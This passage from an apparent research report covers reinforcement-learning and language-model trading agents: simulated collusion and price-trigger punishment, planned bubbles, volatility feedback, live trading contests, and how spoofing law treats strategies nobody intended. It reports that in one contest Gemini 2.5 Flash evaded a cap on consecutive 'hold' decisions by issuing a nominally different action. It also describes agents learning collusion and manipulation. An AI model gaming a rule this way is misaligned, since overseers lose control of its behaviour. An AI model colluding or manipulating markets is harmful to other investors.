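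p = 1 + (speculators' orders + noise traders' orders) / 500

Suppose the value is 2 and the noise traders' orders happen to cancel out. The table shows what the speculators can earn.

| Speculators' behaviour | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 and 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 each |
| Perfect cartel | 125 and 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 each |
| One leaves the cartel | 187.5 and 125 | 1.625 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

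Each order raises the price that both speculators pay. A speculator that maximizes only its own profit ignores the cost to the other, so both buy more than they would if they were maximizing their combined profit. They could earn more by forming a cartel and buying less, but in a single period either one always gains by leaving it.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale from competition to a perfect cartel:

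Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Two speculators in a perfect cartel earn only 12.5% more than they would by competing, so even a high score means a modest gain. Nine speculators would earn 178% more.

### Punishment learned from prices

Each agent observed the current value, the previous value and the previous price, then chose one of 15 order sizes. Its reward was its own trading profit. The agents could not communicate or observe each other's orders. They often chose at random early in training and almost never did later. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, and each simulation continued until every agent's preferred choices had stayed the same for a million consecutive periods.

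When the noise traders' orders were tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score was about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Each agent earned about 54 per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108.

Dou and colleagues then disturbed the trained agents with an unexpected noise order that moved the price against them. The agents traded as before when this order was about 0.25% of a speculator's usual order. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount each time, and slightly more aggressively than usual in the period after. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. The agents hold back while prices look normal and compete hard for a while after an extreme price, since such a price may mean that somebody has ordered too much.

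In another test, Dou and colleagues forced one agent to place a larger order for a single period. That agent earned more at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When they removed the previous price from the agents' observations, the score dropped to zero, which is good evidence that the extra profits depended on reacting to past prices.

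The agents learned this without any idea of punishing a rival. Dou and colleagues explain it in roughly these steps:

1. While both agents choose mostly at random, large orders earn more on average, so both come to prefer them.
2. As random choices become rare, both agents keep placing large orders. Prices are extreme, profits are low, and the agents' estimates for this situation fall.
3. A large order after a moderate price leads back to this poor situation, so its estimated value falls too. Eventually it drops below the estimate for a small order, which has hardly changed since early training.
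4. Both agents switch to small orders after moderate prices. Their profits rise, which confirms the choice. After an extreme price, a large order still has the highest estimate, and this produces the punishment.

### Giving up on large orders too early

When the noise traders' orders had a standard deviation of 100, each speculator could infer little from the price about what the other had done. The agents did not react when Dou and colleagues forced one of them to trade more, but the score was still about 0.7.

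The cause was a bias in learning. When the value is 2, a competitive order of 167 earns 55.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 33 due to noise. For a cartel order of 125, the standard deviation is 25. After bad luck with a large order, the agent lowers its estimate of that order's profit and stops choosing it, so later results cannot correct the estimate. After good luck, the agent keeps choosing the order, and later results bring the estimate back to the true average. Because profits from large orders vary more, bad luck makes the agents abandon them too often.

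Dou and colleagues call the low-noise result "artificial intelligence" and the high-noise result "artificial stupidity". They prove that even fully rational traders could not sustain a price-trigger strategy when noise is high, or when too few investors ignore the news. The score is lowest at noise levels between the two extremes. Goldstein (2026) writes in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that collusion occurs at low and high noise "but not in the middle", although Dou and colleagues report scores above zero at every noise level.

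It is debatable whether the high-noise result counts as collusion. Dou and colleagues say agents collude if their profits are above the competitive level and an agent could gain in the short term by trading in a way that costs the others money. This definition doesn't require intent or punishment. Other investors are no better off if they lose money to a learning error rather than to deliberate collusion, but a rival can exploit an error more easily.

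In experiments that varied the agents' learning rates in the noisy market, both agents scored between 0.7 and 0.8 when each had a rate of 0.1, which makes estimates react strongly to the latest result. When one agent's rate was 0.001 instead, that agent scored 1.2 and the other 0.1. When both rates were 0.001, both scored about 0.2. Each owner has a reason to lower its agent's learning rate, but if both do so, most of the extra profit disappears. Dou and colleagues reply that when agents could learn their own learning rates, both settled on high ones. That may not hold for firms, whose engineers can test a lower rate and see that it earns more.

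The collusion that arose under low noise was harder to break up. The agents did not need to be identical to collude, since scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 across 16 combinations of learning rates, but they were all Q-learners.

### What collusion does to prices

Collusion makes prices less accurate because speculators who trade less put less of their information into the price. If the value is 2, the price is 1.67 under competition and about 1.58 at a score of 0.75, so the gap between price and value is 25% wider. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of the speculators' orders by the variance of the noise traders' orders. By the model's formulas, this ratio is about 23% lower at a score of 0.75 than under competition.

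They also find lower liquidity, but this depends on their definition, which is how much a noise order changes the market maker's holdings. By that measure, the same formulas give a fall of about 30%. Measured by price impact, which is more familiar, liquidity barely changes in the main version, because an order still moves the price by 0.002 per unit.

For the same reason, collusion does not increase the noise traders' losses in that version. In the high-noise simulations they lost about 20 per period, the same amount their own price impact would cost them under competition. Nearly all the extra profit came from the investors who ignore news, who lost about 88.

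### Agents that plan a bubble

The agents described so far only reacted to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up by the same three economists in which agents also use a planning module to predict how current trades will affect later conditions. The simulated market adds investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who bet against mispricing but have limited capacity.

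Suppose good news raises a stock's value from $100 to $105. The speculators buy heavily and push the price to $108. Trend-followers notice the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $112. The speculators then sell to the trend-followers before the price falls back to $105. This is close to a pump-and-dump, except that several traders carry it out and it starts with real news.

Cooperation of this kind is harder to sustain than trading less. Once the price is far above the value, each speculator is tempted to abandon the plan. If one abandons it early and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish that speculator. In the simulations, the agents overcame both problems with more complex price triggers, again without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they learned to create bubbles and then sell together, which made prices more volatile. Goldstein reports that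 agents without the planning module behaved differently.

As in the earlier manipulation experiments, the designers supplied the trend-followers that the agents exploited, so the result shows only that planning agents can find such a scheme when there are many trend-followers and they do not adapt.

### Would real trading agents collude?

Training took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. If each period lasted one second, that would be between just over three years and about 8,500 years of trading days. At one millisecond per period, it would be between less than a day and about eight and a half years. The economist Hao Yang (2025), discussing *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* at a workshop, asked whether anyone really trains trading agents for so long, and whether market conditions would stay the same while they learned. A firm could train its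 agent in a simulator, but cooperation learned with simulated rivals may fail with real ones.

Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because algorithms don't change their behavior just because they are in a laboratory. This removes one source of error, but not the error that arises when the real market has different traders, rules and data from the simulated one.

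Dou and colleagues chose simple Q-learning because it is easy to interpret, but acknowledge that trading firms may use other methods. More capable agents might collude either more or less. Giving the agents a longer record of past prices and orders strengthened collusion by price triggers, while more careful learning weakened collusion that comes from error.

Entry by competitors is another obstacle to collusion. Dou and colleagues fixed the number of speculators within each simulation. When they raised it from four to nine, the score fell in the low-noise market but rose in the high-noise market, where their theory also predicts a fall. Even in a perfect cartel, each member earns less as the cartel grows, because the total profit stays the same. With a value of 2, two members would earn 62.5 each and nine would earn about 14 each. A newcomer with the same information could also refuse to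 limit its trading. Collusion is therefore most plausible where only a few firms have the relevant information and others cannot easily obtain it.

Other experiments with Q-learners support part of the result. Yang cites a study by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which Q-learning market makers did not undercut one another's prices. Yang also simulated speculators deciding whether to attack a currency. The Q-learners attacked less often than theory suggests, so the same caution prevented crises.

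Dou and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations as real-world evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion. Petrol stations can monitor each other more easily than stock traders can, because they post their prices publicly and sell nearly identical goods. A similar study of financial markets is difficult because, as Goldstein notes, researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms.

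### A learner that moves the prices it learns from

Agents can destabilise prices without colluding at all. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, analyse a mathematical model in which rational investors trade with one large Q-learner, which can also stand for many learners that all behave alike. The learner keeps a single number, Q, for the estimated advantage of buying over selling. After each return R, it updates this number:

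Q ← (1 − α) × Q + 2α × R

The learner buys when Q is positive and sells when it is negative, up to one share. A good dividend raises the return, which raises Q, so the learner buys more. Its buying raises the price further, which increases the return it learns from.

Suppose each $1 rise in the price makes the learner buy enough to add another 50 cents. Those 50 cents make it buy enough to add 25 more, and so on, for a total rise of $2. If each dollar adds a fraction f of a dollar, the total rise is 1/(1 − f) dollars. Banerjee and Szydlowski derive this result for volatility, where f is 2α times the sensitivity of the price to Q. Faster learning or a larger learner therefore makes prices more volatile. If f reached 1, no price would balance supply and demand.

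The effect is strongest when Q is near zero, because a small change can then turn the learner from a seller into a buyer. When Q is very high or low, the learner is already trading close to its limit, so another return hardly changes its demand. The extra price movement reverses later, because the learner's buying makes the stock expensive, which lowers future returns, and Q drifts back.

Other investors can gain on average even when volatility rises, and the learner can make a profit too. Banerjee and Szydlowski show this by extending the model to investors who trade to offset other risks. If more of them want to sell than to buy, the price falls and the learner discovers that buying is profitable. Its buying gives sellers a better price but means more competition for the other buyers. This theoretical result assumes that the rational investors can work out exactly how the learner behaves.

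### Deep networks learning at the same time

In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) tested deep networks in a more realistic simulation. They based the prices of ten large American stocks on historical data about the companies and on investors' demand for the shares. One, two or five DDPG agents learned how much of their money to put into a stock, and their trades moved its price. Gufler and colleagues prevented collusion by giving the agents no information that depended on past trading decisions, so the experiment does not test whether deep networks collude.

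They compared the agents with ideal traders who knew exactly how the market worked. The table shows average returns per period on new simulated data, calculated from their results. The percentage in the first column is the agents' combined starting wealth as a share of the stock's total market value.

| Traders and combined wealth | Learning agents | Ideal traders |
|---|---|---|
| One, 1% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
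| Five, 1% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| One, 10% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Five, 10% | −1.8% | 1.2% |

The agents correctly learned to invest more when the signals were good and less when the agents themselves were large enough to move the price. But groups of five invested too much, the opposite of the caution that produced collusion in the noisy market of Dou and colleagues.

Gufler and colleagues attribute much of the problem to random trades during training. Each agent experiments with random trades, which move the price, so the other agents learn from misleading returns. When the five traders in a market together had 10% of the stock's value, an agent trained beside four ideal traders later earned about 2.8% more per period than one trained beside four other learners.

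However, a separate breakdown of their results attributes less of the shortfall to the agents' experimenting. In that market, five agents fell about 3.0 percentage points short of the ideal traders. Random trading by the other agents during training accounted for 1.0 point. Another 2.9 points arose because the agents had difficulty learning a good response, even to opponents that had stopped experimenting. The agents' opponents were easier to profit from than ideal traders, which offset 0.9 points. A backtest on recorded prices would miss all these effects.

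### Selling together

Similar strategies become dangerous when losses force the funds using them to sell. Suppose ten funds hold the same stock. The first must sell if the price falls 2% below its starting level, the second at 4%, and so on up to 20%. If each fund's sale lowers the price by another 2 percentage points, an initial fall of 2% forces all ten to sell, and the price ends 22% below its starting level. If each sale lowers the price by only 1 point, the first fund sells, the price stops at 3% below its starting level, and no other fund has to sell. Larger funds move the price more when they sell, so a small increase in their size can turn a minor fall into a crash.

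Something similar happened to quantitative hedge funds in August 2007, though reinforcement learning had no known role. These funds used statistical rules to buy some stocks and sell others short, and many held similar positions. In the week of August 6, several lost heavily, starting on days when the overall stock market was rising. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy that bought recent losers and sold recent winners short. It lost nearly 7% from Tuesday to Thursday, then gained nearly 6% on Friday.

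Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to close their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash. This moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then sold as well. The rapid recovery fits that explanation, since news about the companies would probably have had a lasting effect on prices. But they inferred this from returns, without records of who sold what.

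*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (October 2026) models how chatbots that help people manage their savings could lead to simultaneous selling because they depend on a few language models. It points to a shared formula, overlapping investments and automatic selling to reduce risk. It also cites evidence that language models' forecasts extrapolate from recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts do, which could lead many clients to sell after the same fall.

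The paper measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. This equals the chance that two randomly chosen units of usage belong to the same provider. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot usage, and the index was 0.66. For business spending on language models, which is closer to what wealth managers buy, it was about 0.28. Neither figure measures how much invested money follows a model's advice, and clients of the same provider can still receive different advice because their circumstances differ.

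*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested trading agents in a simulated stock market, using language models rather than agents trained by reinforcement learning. In one test, a program sold enough shares to cause a price fall that the market could absorb without the agents. With 600 agents running on Google's Gemini, the fall became a flash crash in 58% of runs, even though the agents bought some shares as the price fell. With 800 agents, it became a flash crash in 92% of runs.

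In another test, which began with a crash the size of the one in May 2010, 400 agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek made the crash deeper. Unlike the colluding speculators, these agents had nothing to gain from behaving alike. They sold 66% of their investors' shares at least 5% below value, and those investors ended up 6.9% behind someone who had kept their shares.

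## How have learning agents done in live trading?

Few researchers have published live results for reinforcement-learning agents, and the published tests are short. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Algorithmic Trading*, Pricope (2021) complained that hardly anyone had tried such agents on real-time trading platforms. More live tests have appeared since, but most of the recent ones involve language models. In the language-model contests, a general-purpose model is told to make money but is not trained on profit, so its results are little evidence of what agents learn from a profit reward.

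Many of these tests also use paper trading, in which a program records pretend trades at live market prices. Paper trading avoids some of the worst faults of a backtest because the prices are new, but which orders would have filled is still a guess. *FinRL-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists delays, partly filled orders and waiting behind other orders in the queue among the problems that appear only with real money.

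### Agents trained on profit

In the earliest of these tests, Liu and colleagues, who built the FinRL-Meta library, paper-traded the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index from 3 to 16 September 2021 and ten cryptocurrencies over almost the same dates. *Dynamic Datasets and Market Environments for Financial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar test, from 1 to 12 September 2022, of a PPO agent retrained before each trading day.

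*FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 contest in which 46 teams entered agents for trading the Dow stocks. The organisers tested the agents on 15 trading days before the entry deadline and six after it, so only the second period was certain to be new to the teams. The table gives the returns of the top three teams, which can be compared with the market's.

| Team | 25 October to 14 November | 15 to 22 November |
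|---|---|---|
| SZU-FIN-621 | 1.05% | −0.03% |
| Nik-Elena | 3.50% | 0.04% |
| WeCan | 2.35% | −0.05% |
| Dow Jones index | 5.42% | 0.80% |

All three trailed the index in both periods. Their accounts barely changed in value in the second, which suggests they held mostly cash. Wang and colleagues report that the teams had better risk-adjusted returns than the index, but according to a note on their results, the Sharpe ratios are wrong. Six days is also far too short to judge an agent. Before each trading day, the organisers retrained the agents on the previous eight days, so they were testing a training method rather than one fixed policy.

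The contests of 2024 and 2025 went back to withheld historical data, partly because frequent retraining took too long. One entry in 2025 returned 343% with a drawdown of 92%, but this was a backtest on prices from 2019 to 2023, so it doesn't count as a live result.

In *Combining Deep Learning on Order Books with Reinforcement Learning for Profitable Trading* (2023), the two Q-learning agents that did best in a backtest lost £2,400 and £2,640 when they traded the pound and the euro against the dollar in real time for an hour each. The simulated market had paused while the agents calculated their next action, but the real market kept moving, so they missed some steps and traded too late. An hour is too short to show whether the agents would have made money on faster hardware.

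The best result comes from the *FinRL-X* paper-trading account, which gained 19.8% from 26 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost 2.5%. The account combined two strategies. One used reinforcement learning to divide money among Nasdaq-100 stocks, and the other moved money between groups of assets by fixed rules.

The account was more than twice as volatile as the fund, and it fell 12.2% from its peak after a sharp move in a leveraged product (one that multiplies gains and losses). Its Sharpe ratio of 1.96 is about 1.2 standard errors above zero over such a short period, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that the gain is statistically significant. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In their backtest from 2018 to 2025, the learned allocation used without a separate timing rule turned $1 into $2.33, compared with $2.63 for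 the S&P 500 fund.

Neagu and colleagues entered a Q-learning agent in a live contest, FinMMEval 2026, to trade Tesla shares and Bitcoin. They chose it for its Sharpe ratio on validation data and kept it even after another of their agents did better in the backtest. This was the right decision, because the other agent's better result might have been luck. But the returns they report end on 12 April 2026, a month before the official live period began.

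### Language models told to make money

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that the company gave each of six models $10,000 of real money and told it to maximise profit. None was specially trained to trade. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and technical indicators and could bet on six cryptocurrencies with borrowed money.

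The first season ended on 3 November 2025, after just over two weeks. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek's model with $10,489. The other four finished with between $4,126 and $5,799. Together, the six turned $60,000 into about $42,300. GPT-5 lost the most, 59% by ForkLog's figures and 63% according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

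A second season began that November with $320,000 at stake, as ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reported. The website Aigazine named Grok 4.20 as the winner, with a gain of 12.1% in two weeks, and reported that most models lost money. Soon after the season ended, Qwen3 Max, the previous winner, had $5,953 left of its initial $10,000. Aigazine is not a strong source, but one would expect a reversal like this if luck had decided much of the first season. Nof1 itself warned that a single short season could not identify the best trading model.

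Some of the losses had little to do with forecasting. In early trials, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results, until Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. Several models also read price lists in the wrong order, despite a note explaining it.

One trial produced a small case of rule-gaming. Nof1 had temporarily limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's reasoning text contained objections to the limit. The model then issued a trading plan, which counted as a different action, gave a neutral explanation for it, and went back to holding. This complied with the rule but defeated its purpose, though it harmed no one.

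*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran a larger test with pretend money. In it, 21 language models each managed a portfolio of 15 American stocks and cash for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Every model gained between 1.8% and 6.3%, so rising prices probably explain much of the result. The same models also bet on Polymarket, a website where people trade on the outcome of events, and 17 of them lost money. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket.

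Yu and colleagues argue that the models were not guessing at random, because substituting older decisions lowered the calculated returns. But on stocks, two-day-old decisions did very slightly better than fresh ones, which is hard to reconcile with skilful use of the day's news.

By contrast, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days in DeepFund, another live test, according to Ren and colleagues, but the S&P 500 fell 6.9% over the same days.

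### A winner that had lost to random trades

The FinMMEval contest shows how quickly a ranking can change. Rashid, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe their entry in *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*. For Tesla, eight copies of a language model each studied one kind of information, such as news or company filings, and a ninth step combined their advice. For Bitcoin, the system used three simple rules and no language model.

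By 4 June, after about three and a half weeks, the system was up 2.0% on Tesla and 6.4% on Bitcoin. By the end of June, it had gained 13.5% on Tesla, where buying and holding lost nearly 15%, and ranked first among the agents. On Bitcoin it had lost 5.3%, compared with a 23% loss from holding the coin.

The Tesla result covers only 33 trading days, so its Sharpe ratio of 4.10, though very high, is only about 1.5 standard errors above zero. The best of many entrants has also usually been lucky. In a backtest on the previous nine months, the system gained 26% on Tesla, while a program that traded at random gained 42%. On Bitcoin, the system gained 23% and the random program 82%. Rashid and colleagues conclude that skill cannot be told from luck over such short periods.

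Longer trading records make it easier to tell models apart, but only slowly. In a historical test, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that a single year-long run was too short to distinguish most of them, and that a simple trend-following rule earned more than any model.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with language-model analysts, but its paper-trading account ran on the system's fixed backup rules. The paper reports that the account gained 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund, with a larger drawdown than the fund. Because fixed rules ran the account, its gain is not evidence that language models can trade.

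### Thousands of accounts

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test with real money. From 26 February to 18 March 2026, users funded 3,505 accounts that traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies created largely as jokes. The same language model made the decisions for every account, following each owner's settings and written strategy.

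Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about 49% of its starting value. Users still withdrew 92% of the currency they had deposited, so larger accounts probably did better or their owners took money out earlier. The tournament was harsher than ordinary trading because each trade cost 2.3% and the rules periodically eliminated the weakest coin.

A sample of 3,505 accounts is much better than one of six, but the accounts weren't independent tests. They all used the same model in the same three weeks, and on 1 March nearly half of the active accounts bought the same coin within an hour.

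The same company then ran a second system that bet on about 100 assets with borrowed money, mostly in paper accounts of $10,000. Between 8 June and 26 July 2026, its agents lost $217,000 in total, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. In a four-day comparison in August, they made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for human customers of the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. But the paper accounts left out slippage and charges for holding positions, so real accounts would have done worse.

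### How much freedom do firms give these systems?

Banks have used reinforcement learning for years in the narrower job of executing orders. JPMorgan began using a system called LOXM in its European share-trading business in 2017, and the Royal Bank of Canada launched Aiden in 2020. The banks sell these services to clients, so their praise for the systems is weak evidence. An execution desk handles many orders a day, so a bank could run a much better test than any of the contests above by randomly assigning orders to the learned system or an older program and comparing the costs within months.

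St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported on 20 November that professional traders think the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them employed for a while, though they have an obvious interest in thinking so.

Retail brokers have moved faster. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists several American firms that opened customer accounts to AI agents within a few months:

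- Public began introducing its agents on 31 March 2026.
- Robinhood let customers connect agents for share trading on 27 May, and added options soon afterwards.
- Coinbase introduced a tool for cryptocurrency on 11 June.
- SoFi launched a product called Composer in late June.

Robinhood says that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents its customers connect, and that customers bear all the risk. An ordinary customer can so give an agent more freedom than many professional traders think wise. Members of Congress have asked regulators about these products. The agents customers connect are generally language models, not agents trained by being rewarded for profit.

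Written instructions may not be enough to keep such an agent safe. In the second system that Barton and colleagues studied, the designers asked the model to work out how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close its position. Agents that stated this distance bet no less than the others. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8% of their positions, compared with 1.2% for the others, probably because they were already taking bigger risks. Barton and colleagues recommend putting limits in the software that sends the orders.

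Trading software that doesn't learn can also fail. In late July 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began installing new code on its eight order-sending servers, but missed one. That server still held an old, disused function, and on 1 August the new system switched it on by accident. The server then kept sending orders after customers' requests had been met, and nothing stopped it in time. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

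### Has a learning agent manipulated a real market?

None of these live tests shows a reinforcement-learning agent manipulating prices. They were unlikely to show it, because most of the agents trained on profit traded on paper, using simulated orders that never reach the exchange. The examples of learned manipulation in earlier sections all come from simulations. Whether a trading firm's own agent has manipulated prices in a real market is unknown.

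The lack of a public example is weak evidence that no learning agent has manipulated prices in live trading. Firms keep their strategies and training methods secret. Public order data usually show the price and size of an order but not who placed it, so an outsider who notices a large buy order disappear just after a sale can't tell whether the same trader placed both orders. Honest market makers also cancel orders routinely.

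Exchanges and regulators can link orders to accounts, but their records don't show whether a person wrote the strategy or a program learned it. A regulator could punish a firm for spoofing without finding out which. The firm itself may not know that its agent has learned to spoof if it checks only the agent's profits.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a learning agent has manipulated a real market, then hears of no such case. If a case would become public 90% of the time, their estimate should fall to about 9%. If it would become public 5% of the time, their estimate should fall only to about 49%. Nobody knows how often such cases would become public, but the chance is probably higher for crude manipulation that costs other traders millions than for an agent that gains a cent or two per share.

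## Who answers for manipulation that nobody intended?

Under American law, spoofing is an offence only if the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it. If an agent learned to spoof by trial and error, perhaps nobody had that intention. European law puts more weight on an order's effect. Both systems also require controls on automated trading, so a firm can be liable even if its staff did not know what its agent was doing.

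### Intent and recklessness in American law

Congress banned spoofing in 2010 by amending the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and similar contracts. The text, as reproduced on FindLaw, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or ...". The same subsection bans intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period. It also bans "violating" bids or offers, such as buying above the lowest available offer, and that clause does not mention intent.

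The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these markets. Its guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), does not count reckless, negligent or accidental trading as spoofing. A single order can break the law, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to manipulate the price. Cancelling an order in good faith, for example after part of it has filled, is not spoofing.

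The closing-period ban is easier to apply to a learning agent because recklessness is enough to violate it. The CFTC defines recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of it. In a case of benchmark manipulation, a firm might well be reckless if it rewards its agent for the value of a contract tied to the closing price and never checks how the agent trades near the close. A large effect on the closing price would not by itself show recklessness.

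Shares come under separate securities laws. The main anti-fraud provision is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The CFTC cites court decisions that recklessness can be enough to violate this rule, but one of them requires that the defendant knew of the danger of misleading investors or that the danger was too obvious to miss. A prosecutor might argue that published experiments have made the danger of learned spoofing obvious, but those experiments took place in simulated markets.

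### How prosecutors proved Coscia's intent

Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the spoofing ban. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the appeal ruling that upheld his conviction, Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) described how Coscia used two programs for about ten weeks in 2011 to place a small order on one side of the market and much larger orders on the other.

In one example, Coscia offered to sell five copper contracts at 32755, then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. After the five contracts sold, the program reversed the pattern: it placed sell orders for 184 contracts, bought five back at 32750 and cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about two thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million, and the court sentenced him to three years in prison.

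The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as one of them began to fill or the small order was complete. The trading records matched this design:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
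| Filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | 52% of his small orders |
| Stayed open for over a second | 0.57% | 65% of other fast traders' large orders |

Coscia's average order was also about 16 times the size of his average trade. For other traders, the figure was between 0.9 and 2.6.

Coscia objected that fast traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing clearly separated him from them. Ripple answered that the difference is the trader's intention when placing the order. A trader who places a stop-loss order, which sells a holding if the price falls to a set level, wants it to fill if that happens. But Coscia never wanted his large orders to fill. The court accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved this, but found that the evidence as a whole was enough for a jury to conclude it.

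The same conduct can also count as fraud, which requires an intent to deceive. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the same appeal court confirmed this in August 2025, in a case against three former JPMorgan traders.

### What is left when the strategy was learned

Coscia had noticed from watching his screen that more trades took place when one side of the market was larger than the other. A learning agent can find the same pattern through its rewards without anybody noticing it.

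If an agent learns to place decoy orders on its own, a programmer can't testify about a conversation in which someone asked for them. The only instruction may have been to make money. The code may also have no line that cancels an order when it starts to fill, because the rule is spread across the weights of a neural network. The trading records would still exist and might look much like Coscia's. His records were evidence of what he was thinking, but a learned policy's records are just as consistent with the owner not knowing about the manipulation.

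When regulators asked Coscia why his program cancelled large orders that were at risk of filling, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." This was a poor excuse because he had commissioned the program, but the owner of a learning agent could honestly give a similar answer.

Investigators could test the policy itself by running it in a simulator, putting it in thousands of situations where a large order is about to fill, and counting how often it cancels. They could also remove its ability to cancel and check whether it still places large orders. These tests would give good evidence of what the orders do for the agent. But the law requires a person's intent, and *Coscia* doesn't settle whether a court could find intent in a network. A company can normally be held responsible for what its employees intend at work, but here no employee intended to spoof.

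Some learned strategies might not meet the definition even if a person had planned them. In Cartea and colleagues' model, the market maker sometimes prefers to have its large order filled. The order may still mislead other traders, but the market maker does not simply intend to cancel it.

The legal position changes once someone at the firm learns that its agent is manipulating prices. If an exchange warns the firm and the firm keeps running the agent unchanged, its staff can no longer say they didn't know. Emails, test results and the reasons for choosing one version of the agent over another could all show when they found out. This gives firms an incentive not to check for spoofing, because a firm that never checks is harder to convict than one that finds it and carries on.

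### The European test of misleading orders

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation has applied since July 2016, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Article 12 covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument. It also covers trades and orders that hold, or are likely to hold, the price at an abnormal or artificial level. The article mentions orders and cancellations by algorithmic trading strategies.

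This part of the definition does not require intent, but the part on spreading false information applies only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading. This condition would matter for an agent that also posts on social media, like the one in Byrd's experiment.

A trader can escape liability for a misleading order by showing that they had legitimate reasons for it and followed an accepted market practice. This defence is narrow because regulators must have approved the practice, and they have approved very few.

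Even if the law did not require proof of intent, a regulator would still have to explain why a large order was misleading, because an order that somebody could have accepted was a real offer while it lasted. The trader's purpose is often the best evidence that the order was misleading. Without it, the regulator has to rely on patterns such as how often large orders fill and which trades follow them.

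The most serious penalties also still require intent. The EU directive on criminal penalties for market abuse requires countries to criminalise intentional manipulation, at least in serious cases. Under the regulation, national authorities must be able to fine a company at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover for manipulation, and can consider how responsible the company was when setting the amount.

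### One agent under both systems

Suppose a firm trains an agent to maximize profit and lets it trade. The agent spoofs for three months without any employee knowing. The table shows the likely result under the main rules, assuming the agent traded in the markets each rule covers.

| Rule | Fault required | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban (futures) | Intent to cancel | Probably no liability |
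| US closing-period ban (futures) | Recklessness | Liable if the agent disrupted the close and the firm ignored an obvious danger |
| US Rule 10b-5 (shares) | Intent or severe recklessness | Liable only if the firm ignored an obvious danger |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | None for misleading orders | Probably a fine |
| EU criminal penalties | Intent | Probably no conviction |
| Duties to control trading systems | Inadequate controls | Liable if testing or monitoring was poor |

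The firm is much worse off in Europe, mainly because of fines. An employee who knew nothing is unlikely to go to prison under either system.

### Duties to test, supervise and stop

Some lawyers and officials think existing duties of supervision cover much of the problem. The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers that send orders to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to manage the financial and regulatory risks. The SEC used this rule against Knight Capital after the firm's faulty software release in 2012 caused unintended runaway orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle, and the SEC did not need to show that anyone had meant to send the orders.

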